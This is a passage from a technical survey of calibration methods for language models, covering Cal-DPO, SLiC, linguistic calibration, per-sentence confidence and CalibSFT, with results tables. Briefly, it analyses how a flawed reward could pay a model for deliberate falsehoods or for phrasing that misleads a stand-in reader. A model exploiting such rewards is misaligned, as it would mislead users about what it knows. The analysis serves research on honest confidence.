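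Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, saw the same decline when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO. They were particularly concerned about mathematics, where the preferred response is often the correct solution. Their remedy gives each implicit reward a target. Let u(y) = log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which is DPO's implicit reward divided by β. For a preferred response A and a rejected response B, the Cal-DPO loss is

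−log σ(u(A) − u(B)) + (u(A) − 1/(2β))² + (u(B) + 1/(2β))².

The first term is the DPO loss without β. The other two pull u(A) up toward 1/(2β) and u(B) down toward −1/(2β). The paper calls a model scale calibrated if u(y) equals the true reward of y divided by β. Since nobody knows the true reward, the researchers set it to ½ for every preferred response and −½ for every rejected one, however close the choice was.

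If d is the gap u(A) − u(B) and m is the average of the two values, the squared terms add up to 2m² + (d − 1/β)²/2, so their sum is smallest when the average is zero and the gap is 1/β. With β = 0.1, the sum is 64 for values of 5 and 3, 40 for −1 and −3, and 32 for 1 and −1. The first term is the same for all three pairs. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes a very similar method that keeps only the squared terms.

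The table shows accuracy after training on UltraFeedback, a large set of preference pairs.

| Benchmark | Before | DPO | Cal-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 28.1% | 21.8% | 34.9% |
| MATH (competition math) | 2.0% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 3.2% | 10.5% | 21.7% |
| ARC (school science) | 58.3% | 61.3% | 63.2% |

DPO lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a school math test, while Cal-DPO raised it. Two other preference methods also reached 33% to 34% without the squared terms, so those terms aren't the only way to avoid DPO's drop. Cal-DPO's gain on IFEval is more distinctive, since the best of the other methods reached 13.3%. Cal-DPO also kept the implicit rewards of preferred responses positive and rising during training.

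None of these results measures confidence. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues distinguish their use of "calibration" from its use in work that compares a model's confidence with its chance of being right.

### Likelihoods that rank responses by quality

SLiC addresses an older problem in summarization and similar tasks. A model is usually trained on one reference text per input, so it never learns directly which of two other outputs is better, and its probabilities can rank outputs poorly. One symptom is that beam search, which keeps several partial outputs at each step and returns the most likely complete one, produces worse output when it keeps too many candidates.

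Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, had a fine-tuned model write several candidates for each training input. They scored each candidate by its similarity to the reference text, using the model's internal representations. For a better candidate A and a worse candidate B, the ranking loss is

max(0, δ − log P(A) + log P(B)),

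where P is the probability the model gives to the whole text and δ is a margin. The loss is zero once log P(A) exceeds log P(B) by at least δ. With δ = 1, candidate A must be about 2.7 times as likely as B. A second term keeps the model close to its earlier behavior.

After this training, output quality kept rising as beam search considered more candidates. On four summarization datasets, the ranking loss raised ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference, by an average of 4.3% relative to fine-tuning alone. A variant whose margin grew with the difference in quality raised it by 3.6%. The researchers conclude that the order of the candidates matters more than the exact differences in quality between them.

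In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) replaced similarity to a reference with human preference. They either used existing human comparisons directly or sampled eight summaries from the model and ranked them with a second model trained on those comparisons. In a test with 100 Reddit posts, human raters chose the SLiC-HF summary as the best of four 73% of the time and the human-written reference 13% of the time.

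Raters also preferred summaries from a 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF model to those from a 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, by 66% to 34%. The SLiC-HF summaries were slightly longer, and the two models were about equal when the researchers controlled for length.

Preference training does not guarantee that a model will rank preferred responses above rejected ones. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) measures how often preference-tuned models give the preferred response the higher probability. Many leading models fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of what perfect optimization would achieve. DPO rarely corrected pairs that the model had ranked wrongly before training.

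### Why neither implies calibrated confidence

Suppose a question has one right answer and two wrong ones, and a model adds "95% sure" to whichever answer it gives. Preference training changes the probabilities as follows.

| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, "95% sure" | 40% | 60% |
| First wrong answer, "95% sure" | 30% | 20% |
| Second wrong answer, "95% sure" | 30% | 20% |

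The right answer has become 1.5 times as likely, and each wrong one has become less likely by the same factor. The values of u are therefore ±log 1.5, or about ±0.41, which match Cal-DPO's targets if β is 1.23. The right answer is also three times as likely as either wrong one. Since log 3 is about 1.1, which exceeds the margin of 1, SLiC's ranking loss is zero.

If the model samples its answers to many such questions, it is right 60% of the time but states 95% confidence. Replacing "95%" with "60%" in every response would make it perfectly calibrated without changing either loss, as long as the probabilities stayed the same.

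A model's stated confidence can also be calibrated when the model is calibrated in neither of the other senses. Suppose a model without preference training gives a clumsily worded right answer 50% of the time, a clear right answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer 40% of the time, always adding "60% sure". Its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But it is least likely to give the clear answer, which people prefer, and its implicit rewards are all still zero.

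### Effects on confidence

The main results for Cal-DPO, SLiC and SLiC-HF cover accuracy, text quality and preference, but not ECE. We can still calculate the methods' likely effect in the earlier example, where "I'm sure" wins 60% of the pairs against "I'm not sure" and DPO with β = 0.1 makes the model say "I'm sure" 98% of the time.

Cal-DPO with the same β settles at about 81%, because the squared terms limit the gap. SLiC's ranking loss alone, with a margin of 1, settles at 73%. It would give the same 73% whether "I'm sure" won 51% or 99% of the pairs, because the loss depends on which phrase wins more often, not by how much. Both methods exaggerate less than DPO here, but neither makes the model use the phrase as often as it is right.

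Researchers have measured the effects of ordinary preference training, mostly on the probabilities that models assign to their answers. The results disagree about how much harm it does:

- *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) finds that instruction tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns from example responses, damages calibration significantly. RLHF then adds little further harm.
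- Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, first found no consistent trade-off between alignment and calibration. Under stricter conditions of analysis, they found that alignment consistently harmed calibration.
- Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, report a severe loss of calibration after alignment. Averaging a model's weights from before and after alignment recovered much of it, and some of these mixtures were more accurate than either original.

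*Know When You're Wrong* concludes generally that DPO makes confidence less reliable, but its comparison of training methods shows more mixed results. These results are averages over seven tasks, for a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
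| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

DPO lowered ECE but made confidence slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy rose by 3.1 percentage points, which could explain about two thirds of the drop in ECE if average confidence had stayed the same. On GSM8K, AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629.

### Restoring calibrated answer probabilities

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, tried to correct models' overconfidence after preference training. They measured confidence on multiple-choice questions as the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of the four letters. They attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model favors the preferred response in a pair more strongly than people do. They argue that this collapse extends to multiple-choice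 questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

Their first method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the aligned model on questions with known answers. The loss is −log π(correct letter), the negative of the logarithmic score.

The second method, regularized CFT (RCFT), also trains the model to predict the text of the question, which raises accuracy further but makes overconfidence harder to avoid. RCFT therefore adds a calibration term. It groups questions by the highest probability the model gives any answer letter, calculates the accuracy in each group, and trains the model to move its probabilities toward that accuracy. It regroups the questions after each round. When trained with the calibration term alone, the model ended up guessing at random, with near-zero ECE and 25% accuracy.

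The paper explains the need for this term with an accuracy threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach while being perfectly calibrated. Calibration need not reduce accuracy below this threshold, but above it there is a trade-off between the two. The researchers do not know where the threshold lies for a given model. A separate program could correct the probabilities afterwards without changing any answers, so the trade-off applies only to what a single network can learn.

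They trained four aligned models on 3,000 questions and tested them on 2,000 others from the same sources.

| Model | ECE before | CFT | RCFT | Accuracy before | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu) | 0.195 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% |
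| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% |

CFT lowered ECE by about two thirds or more and slightly raised accuracy. RCFT's accuracy gains of 17 to 23 points are surprisingly large for 3,000 training questions. They mostly did not carry over to a separate science test, where Llama's accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.9%.

The same experiments show that confidence calibration has little to do with ranking. Xiao, Hou and colleagues also measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to the preferred response in each pair. Before CFT, OLMo did so for 75% of pairs and Vicuna for only 23%, yet their ECEs were similar. CFT changed these shares by less than two percentage points but sharply reduced ECE.

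A later test by several of the same researchers was much less favorable to CFT. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same four models on general questions and instructions, then compared CFT with their own method, CALM, on multiple-choice questions.

| Model | ECE before | CFT | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu) | 0.178 | 0.171 | 0.105 |
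| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.175 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.181 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.204 | 0.082 |

CFT made two of the four models worse. Even when the training and test questions came from the same collection, its ECE was about 0.24 for every model, far above the 0.024 to 0.065 in the original. Accuracy rose by 5 to 12 points in that test, compared with 1 to 4 in the original. This may be because the models fitted the training questions more closely and became overconfident on new ones. A proper score gives the right incentive only if the model cannot memorize the answers.

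CALM fits the model to the training answers while adjusting a scale and a shift for each token. It chooses the scale and shift that make the model's predictions on other inputs as spread out as possible, which lowers confidence without needing the right answers. This is not a proper scoring rule, since it would make an already cautious model worse, but it works here because the models start out overconfident. Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, and the results for Llama and Mistral varied considerably between runs.

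A simpler remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one constant before converting them to probabilities. It never changes which letter is most likely. With a constant fitted to the same kind of questions, ECE was between 0.02 and 0.06 for all four models, mostly lower than with CALM. With a constant fitted to other data, Llama's ECE rose from 0.178 to 0.251.

The table compares the three meanings of calibration.

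| Meaning | What is calibrated | To what | How it is measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | Stated confidence or answer probability | How often the answers are right | ECE; the Brier score also reflects discrimination |
| Reward-scale calibration (Cal-DPO) | The implicit reward of each response | The true reward, in practice ½ or −½ | Distance from the target; whether preferred responses keep positive rewards |
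| Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC, SLiC-HF) | The order of responses by probability | Their order by similarity to a reference or by human preference | Share of pairs in the right order; quality of the likeliest responses |

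## Confidence in long-form text

A short answer is right or wrong, so one number can describe its chance of being right, but a paragraph makes many claims. If a biography contains ten claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, then 90% of the claims will be true on average, but only about 35% of such biographies will be free of errors. A reader can't tell from either figure which claims to doubt. Training is also harder, because no answer key covers every claim a model might write.

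In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) score the forecasts a reader makes after reading the text. Suppose a doctor reads a case note written by a model, forecasts which condition the patient has, and then chooses a treatment. The note may contain dozens of claims, but the doctor's forecast assigns a probability to each possible condition, so a proper scoring rule can compare it with the patient's actual condition.

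### Scoring a reader's forecasts

Suppose a reader uses a model's passage z to forecast the answer to a question x on the same topic. The forecast f(x, z) gives a probability to each possible answer. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. The strictest version of this definition requires the whole set of probabilities to be calibrated. Band and colleagues measure a weaker version, which requires only that the reader's top answer be right as often as its probability implies.

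The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the right answer. Unlike the logarithmic rewards discussed earlier, it does not give a perfect score to a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. A passage that leads the reader away from the right answer gets a very low score even if it is worded tentatively, so the reward needs no separate bonus for correctness.

Band and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 7B on questions from TriviaQA. A language model first turned each question into a request for a paragraph. One request asked about the classic book whose young hero hides in an apple barrel aboard a ship.

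The first stage of training teaches the model to express confidence, and roughly how much. For each of 10,000 requests, the researchers sampled eight paragraphs from the model and had Anthropic's Claude 2 summarize them in one. The summary expresses more confidence, as a percentage or in words, in claims that appear in more of the eight paragraphs. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these summaries.

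The second stage, reinforcement learning with PPO, needs a forecast for every passage the model writes. Getting these from people or from Claude would be too expensive, so two smaller models stand in for the reader. One lists the answers that the passage offers to the question, and the other assigns each a probability. Both learned from forecasts that Claude had made from earlier passages.

The second of these models rates each answer separately, so its probabilities can add up to more than 100%. A passage could therefore earn a higher reward by expressing 90% confidence in each of several rival answers. To prevent this, Band and colleagues subtract five times the difference between the total and 1. Inflating every probability by a fifth would raise the logarithm by 0.18, but the penalty would lower the reward by 1. Any penalty weight above 1 keeps the rule proper, because the logarithm of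 a number never exceeds that number minus 1.

A further penalty discourages the model from drifting from its fine-tuned version. The researchers also set a floor of 0.0001 on the right answer's probability, so its logarithm can't fall below −9.21.

### A passage with numbers

Asked about the apple barrel, the trained model wrote that there was a 75% chance the book was *Treasure Island*, 15% *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 5% *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* and 5% another book. The table shows the reward for this reply under each possible right answer, without the two penalties, next to the reward for a passage that names only *Treasure Island* and expresses no doubt.

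| Right answer | Hedged passage | Certain passage |
|---|---|---|
| *Treasure Island* | ln 0.75 = −0.29 | 0 |
| *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* | ln 0.15 = −1.90 | −9.21 |
| *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* | ln 0.05 = −3.00 | −9.21 |
| A book the passage doesn't name | −9.21 | −9.21 |

The right answer is *Treasure Island*, so the certain passage would have scored slightly higher here. But if the stated chances are accurate, the hedged passage scores −1.11 on average and the certain one scores −2.30.

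The reward also gives credit for a second guess. When asked what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, the model gave a 50% chance to the Maxim gun and 25% each to the silencer and the machine gun. The correct answer is the silencer, so the passage scores ln 0.25, or −1.39. A comparison model trained only for factual accuracy named the Maxim machine gun without hedging, which would score −9.21. An accuracy test counts both passages as wrong.

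The last row of the table points to a weakness in the reward. If the reader gives no probability to titles that the passage leaves out, the 5% for "another book" never adds to the reward. Dividing that 5% among the three named titles would raise the reward whenever one of them is right and would not lower it otherwise. The reward therefore encourages the model to divide 100% among the answers it can name, even if it has good reason to think that none of them is right.

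### Results with simulated and human readers

Claude acted as the simulated reader in most tests. Band and colleagues also hired people to read passages on about 1,000 of the TriviaQA questions. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the reader's top answer was right.

| Model | Simulated reader: accuracy | ECE | Human readers: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for factual accuracy | 63.3% | 0.367 | 59.6% | 0.404 |
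| After the first stage | 61.0% | 0.166 | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| After both stages | 64.7% | 0.108 | 60.1% | 0.116 |
| GPT-4, untrained | 78.0% | 0.220 | – | – |

The model trained for factual accuracy rarely expresses doubt, so readers take its passages as certain and its ECE equals its error rate. Any sensible hedging would lower that ECE, so comparing the two stages is a better test of the reward, which lowered ECE by about a third and raised accuracy by almost four points. With a single passage, the finished model also did as well as a procedure that samples eight passages per request and has Claude summarize them (63.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.112).

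The human readers were not typical users. Band and colleagues selected 15 of 117 candidates in two rounds of tests, and told them to read literally and ignore what they already knew. They later dropped five whose readings often disagreed with Claude's. Even among those who remained, the confidence that readers inferred from the final model's passages correlated at only 0.63 with Claude's readings, compared with 0.89 between readers. The human and Claude readings nevertheless gave almost the same ECE.

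Calibration was worse on harder subjects. Accuracy was 56.9% and ECE 0.213 on school and college science questions, compared with 38.9% and 0.342 on biomedical questions written by experts. If the forecasts were too high at every level, adding ECE to accuracy gives an average confidence of 76% on trivia, 78% on science and 73% on biomedicine. On that assumption, confidence fell by only about 3 points from trivia to biomedicine, while accuracy fell by 26. This may be partly because the model had an incentive to divide 100% among a few named answers. In one biomedical passage, it gave 70% and 20% to two wrong answers and the remaining 10% to the right one.

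Each training passage came with only one question, so the reward didn't cover most of the other claims in the passage. A test on 500 biographies measured the calibration of such claims. Claude split the biographies into single claims, checked them against Wikipedia and converted phrases into probabilities, such as 75% for "likely". ECE was 0.266 after full training, compared with 0.301 after the first stage alone and 0.601 for the model trained for factual accuracy, so most of the improvement came from imitating the summaries. Accuracy was also higher, at 46.8% compared with 39.9% for the factual-accuracy model, but Band and colleagues attribute some of the difference to vaguer claims, which are more often true.

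### What the reward optimizes

The reward measures how useful a passage is to one reader. The same words can be calibrated for one person and not for another, since "probably" may mean 60% to the first and 80% to the second. Percentages are less ambiguous, and many of the trained model's statements use them. Band and colleagues suggest that future work could tailor verbal expressions of confidence to their readers.

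Focusing on readers is practical because calibrated forecasts help them decide when to act. Suppose a reader loses 1 point for acting on a wrong answer and 0.3 for declining to act. She should act whenever her top answer has a probability above 70%. If her forecasts are calibrated in the weaker sense, she can predict how many points she will lose on average, and no other threshold would reduce that loss. Decisions that depend on the probabilities of several answers, such as choosing a treatment that works for two of three possible conditions, need the stricter kind of calibration.

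During training, though, a pair of small models stands in for the reader. If certain phrasing makes them overestimate the probability of the right answer, the writing model can learn to use it without becoming any more informative. LACIE, which trains a model with a simulated listener, has the same problem. The penalty for drift limits this effect. Band and colleagues also took the five versions of the model that the stand-in scored highest and kept the one with the lowest ECE with Claude as the reader. However, Claude had supplied the stand-in's training data, so the two may share some biases. The test with people is more independent, although the researchers decided which participants to keep partly by how well they agreed with Claude.

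### A number after every sentence

A more direct approach is to put numbers on parts of the text. *LoVeC* trains a model to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. The training topics came from WildHallucinations, a collection of subjects that people had asked chatbots about. A judge model compared every sentence with web search results and graded its accuracy, also from 0 to 10. With both numbers rescaled to between 0 and 1, the core of the reward for a sentence with grade f and confidence c is

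f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c).

Its expected value is highest when c equals the expected grade, and the program averages it over all the sentences.

A grade is not quite a probability, because a sentence with one true claim and one false one might get a 5. A confidence of 5 can therefore mean either that a sentence is half right or that it has an even chance of being entirely right. Scoring by sentence avoids splitting the text into claims, but loses this distinction.

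The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when it rated fixed passages, so that every method judged the same sentences. Rank correlation measures how well the order of the confidences matches the order of the grades. The models were trained only on the web topics.

| Method | Web topics: ECE | Rank correlation | Biographies: ECE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
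| Agreement between sampled passages | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning on graded sentences | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.258 | 0.56 |
| GRPO | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| DPO | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.073 | 0.66 |

GRPO and DPO ranked sentences about as well as the sampling method and were much better calibrated. They also ran about 20 times faster, because the model writes its confidence along with the text. When the GRPO model wrote its own passages, its ECE on web topics was higher, at 0.082.

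ECE on the fixed web passages was 0.087 with a squared-error reward instead of the logarithmic one, and 0.108 with a linear reward. Squared error is also a proper scoring rule, so being proper doesn't by itself explain why the logarithmic reward did better. The reason may be that it penalizes confident errors more steeply.

The reward in the published code differs slightly from the formula. It clips and rescales the logarithmic score, raises it to the power 1.5, and adds a small bonus for accuracy. This version fails the safety test described earlier, which requires a right answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence. A true sentence with zero confidence earns −30.1, while a false one earns 31.6. A sentence with an even chance of being true, honestly marked 5, earns 27.7 on average. An honest rating earns more than a deliberate falsehood marked 0 only when the sentence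 has at least about a 95% chance of being true.

The models do not seem to have exploited this. After GRPO, the average passage length went from 134 to 131 words, and the average accuracy grade went from 0.72 to 0.73. The researchers read 100 samples from each trained model and found no repetition or copied templates. A penalty for drift probably helped, and a model that already writes mostly true sentences would rarely try writing false ones on purpose.

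The DPO model gave a low score to a false statement in one sample passage but a high score to one in another. In a passage on stiff person syndrome, an autoimmune disorder, the false statement that doctors treat it with antibiotics got a 2, while accurate sentences got 7 to 9. In a passage on *Daubert*, a US Supreme Court case about scientific testimony, the false claim that a panel of scientific advisors now evaluates expert evidence got an 8. Three sentences later, the model correctly assigned that role to the trial judge and gave the statement a 10.

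### Claim confidence from the final answer alone

*LoVeC* needs a judge for every sentence. Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this on math problems, where a program can check the final answer but nobody has labeled the steps. Their model reasons privately, then writes a solution in separate steps, each with a confidence and a short explanation of any doubt. They wanted to highlight doubtful steps instead of removing them, since later steps depend on earlier ones. They left the private reasoning unscored because confidence is ambiguous there. A step that correctly points out a mistake may be certain to be right and still make success less likely.

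A program combines the step confidences into one number for the whole solution, by multiplying them in one version of the method and taking the lowest in another. It then applies the same reward as RLCR. Wu and colleagues had derived this reward by averaging over thresholds.

Multiplying the step confidences would be correct if errors in different steps were independent and the final answer were right exactly when every step was. But errors cluster, because one mistake often causes others in later steps. Wu and colleagues give the example of a wrong solution with ten steps, each marked 80%. The product is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. That is a sensible confidence for the whole solution, so the reward barely penalizes it, even though every step is overconfident.

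Rewarding the model based on the product of its step confidences can penalize accurate confidences. Suppose a ten-step solution has an 11% chance of being entirely right, and half of its steps are wrong whenever it fails. An average step is then right about 55% of the time. If the model gave every step 55% confidence, the product would be about 0.3%, far below 11%. The reward would push the confidence in each step up toward 80%, because ten steps at 80% multiply to about 11%.

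With the minimum, the model has to give at least one step a confidence of 11%, which encourages it to single out the weakest. But the confidence on that step then becomes an estimate for the whole solution, so it may be lower than the step deserves. The reward also doesn't depend on the exact confidence of any other step, as long as it stays above the lowest.

The table gives results for the steps of solutions to BeyondAIME problems, with GPT-5 judging whether each step was correct.

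| Model | Correct steps | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 55.8% | 0.456 | 0.617 | 0.419 |
| Product | 49.7% | 0.311 | 0.741 | 0.305 |
| Minimum | 53.7% | 0.258 | 0.788 | 0.251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained | 89.1% | 0.130 | 0.719 | 0.104 |

Both versions made the confidences more informative, and the minimum did better on every measure, as expected from the argument. But for whole solutions, the product had a lower ECE (0.166) than the minimum (0.220). The earlier model, which gave a single confidence, had an ECE of 0.177.

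The step confidences remain far too high. If they were too high at every confidence level, the model trained with the minimum stated an average confidence of about 80% for steps that were right 54% of the time. Its Brier score of 0.251 is no better than the 0.249 it would get by giving every step a confidence of 54%, so its good ranking of steps only roughly offsets its overconfidence. Gemini's lower ECE mostly reflects how often its steps are right, since its accuracy hardly varied with its stated confidence.

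### Research agents and longer reports

When agents search for information before writing, researchers must also choose when to ask for their confidence. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked twice in *DualStake*, after the last search and again after the answer. Their agents give short answers from Wikipedia, but the same choice arises in longer research. In models without calibration training, the earlier confidence had the lower ECE, and the model's internal activations at that point better predicted whether the answer would be right.

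The later confidence seems to depend heavily on the earlier one. In cases with wrong answers, the researchers replaced the activations at the end of the first confidence with the average from cases with right answers. This raised the second confidence by up to 0.36 of a digit. The same replacement at the end of the answer raised it by at most 0.07. An agent asked for its confidence at several points may therefore partly repeat its earlier confidence instead of reassessing the evidence.

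DualStake rewards both confidences. Each adds a term proportional to (2s − 1)c, where s is the answer's word overlap with the reference, from 0 to 1, and c is the confidence, limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. Like PPO-C's reward, this is linear in confidence and therefore not proper, so it favors confidences of at least 90% or at most 10%. Even so, for Qwen2.5-7B, average ECE over eight sets of questions fell from 0.518 with a correctness-only reward to 0.178 with DualStake, and AUROC rose from 0.552 to 0.712. RLCR reached an ECE of 0.188 and an AUROC of 0.682, and accuracy was about 37% for all three.

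Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026) argue in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* that directly calibrating a full report is largely infeasible, because an open-ended report has no reference answer. Their system instead plans the sections, breaks the research into specific questions and attaches a confidence to individual claims. Part of the search model computes this confidence from the model's internal state, and the model updates it while thinking, searching and reading.

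The system's confidence was still far from accurate on a benchmark of difficult search questions, where its normalized ECE was 0.34, compared with 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.39 for GPT-4o. Even good calibration on the separate questions would not be enough for a report, because the writing stage selects which findings to include and combines several into one conclusion. If a conclusion needs three findings, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only about 51%.

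## Confidence scores that are calibrated but uninformative

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and states 60% confidence in every answer, its ECE is zero but its AUROC is only 0.5, as in the earlier ten-answer example. A user can tell from these scores how often the model is right, but not which answers to check.

A second hypothetical model is also right 60% of the time, but it states 90% confidence on half of the questions and 30% on the rest, and each number matches its accuracy on those questions. Its ECE is also zero, but its AUROC is 0.81. A user who accepts only the answers at 90% keeps half of all answers and cuts the error rate from 40% to 10%.

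The Brier score does distinguish the two models. Group the answers by stated confidence, and let group k contain a share wₖ of them, with confidence qₖ and accuracy aₖ. If a is the overall accuracy, then

Brier score = Σ wₖ(qₖ − aₖ)² − Σ wₖ(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first sum, called reliability, is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so it is zero for a calibrated model. The second, resolution, measures how far the groups' accuracies are from the overall accuracy. A wide spread is useful, so resolution lowers the score, and lower scores are better. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on overall accuracy. The table adds a model that always states 95%.

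| Stated confidence | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 95% | 0.12 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% or 30% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

A Brier reward therefore favors informative confidence. RLCR's reward is correctness minus the Brier score, so it averages 0.36 for the model that always states 60% and 0.45 for the one that states 90% on some questions and 30% on others.

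Training may still stop at the uninformative model. For a model that starts at 95% on everything, lowering every confidence to 60% achieves more than half of the possible gain in reward and takes no knowledge of individual questions. After that, trying other numbers at random lowers the average reward. Stating 90% instead of 60% raises the average reward by 0.09 on an easy question but lowers it by 0.27 on a hard one. The model has to learn on which questions the higher number earns more reward, and reinforcement learning can teach it this only through the confidences it samples.

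### A narrow starting range

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues showed that language models state only a few different confidence values when sampled repeatedly. They sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B on a large set of math questions. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones.

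Suppose the model picks from a fixed list of confidence values, choosing value i with probability πᵢ. Let uᵢ be the expected reward of that value and J the average reward over all of them. The derivative of J with respect to the raw score (logit) that controls value i is

πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

If πᵢ is small, the derivative for value i is small, however good that value is. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 98% of its responses and 30% in the other 2%. Under the Brier reward, the derivative for the 30% value is 0.008. If the model used both values equally often, the derivative would be 0.106, about 13 times as large. With the 98/2 split, a group of eight responses has only a 15% chance of including at least one that states 30%. The same effect keeps a model that has stopped answering questions from starting again.

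Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in separate runs with three confidence rewards: RLCR, CoCA and DCPO, which uses group-level targets. ECE fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. Eight responses to the same question contained, on average, only about five different confidence values. The RLCR model was 39 percentage points less accurate on MinervaMath, a set of science and math problems, than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower.

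Results on finished models are better than those during training. Across eight math benchmarks, AUROC rose from 0.72 before training to 0.82 after RLCR. The training curves may look worse because the algorithm kept only questions with both right and wrong responses. That removes the very easy and very hard questions, which are the easiest to tell apart.

### CalibSFT

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each question from the original model and replaced the stated confidence in each response with a target:

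target = 0.5 × (share of the 50 responses that are right) + 0.5 × c,

where c is 1 if this response is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, right responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the success rate on the question. A model that cannot tell its right answers to a question from its wrong ones therefore still does best, under any strictly proper rule, by stating its success rate.

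Success rate and correctness are both useful in the target. Success rate alone would give every response to a question the same target, and correctness alone would give only zeros and ones. After fine-tuning on a smaller dataset, AUROC was 0.73 with success rates alone, 0.68 with correctness alone and 0.80 with the even mix. Equal weights also give every correct response a higher target than every incorrect one, regardless of how hard the questions are.

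The mixed target trains a model that can judge individual answers to give overly cautious confidence scores. If the model can tell that an answer to the same question is 90% likely to be right, the average target for such answers is only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The Brier reward in the next stage can correct this, because it compares the stated confidence only with whether the answer itself is right.

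Because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1, Wang and colleagues drew 349 examples for each of the 100 possible targets. The model learned what confidence to state from all of these examples, but it learned how to reason and answer only from those with correct answers, so that it would not imitate mistakes.

Because balanced training examples no longer reflect how often the model is right, balancing slightly worsened the fine-tuned model's Brier score (from 0.166 to 0.173) and AUROC (from 0.82 to 0.80). But it also reduced the share of confidences at 0 or 1 from about 76% to 14%. The comparison covers only the fine-tuned models, so it does not show how much the wider range of confidences helps in reinforcement learning.

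The table shows averages over the eight math benchmarks. Rewarding Doubt fixes the answer and then scores the confidence with the logarithmic score.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.332 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.173 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.144 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.128 |
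| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% | 0.169 | 0.811 | 0.155 |
| Rewarding Doubt with CalibSFT | 67.6% | 0.143 | 0.870 | 0.129 |

CalibSFT lowered average ECE and raised average AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods tested. The gain for RLCR recurred in three repetitions with different random seeds. RLCR's three most common confidence values accounted for 68% of its responses without CalibSFT and 21% with it.

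Wang and colleagues also measured the share of questions each model could answer if a user accepted only its high-confidence answers. They used half of the questions to choose a confidence threshold that would, with 95% probability, keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 10%. On the other half, RLCR could answer 31% of the questions, and RLCR after CalibSFT could answer 63%. A model with the same accuracy that gave every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one could answer 82%.

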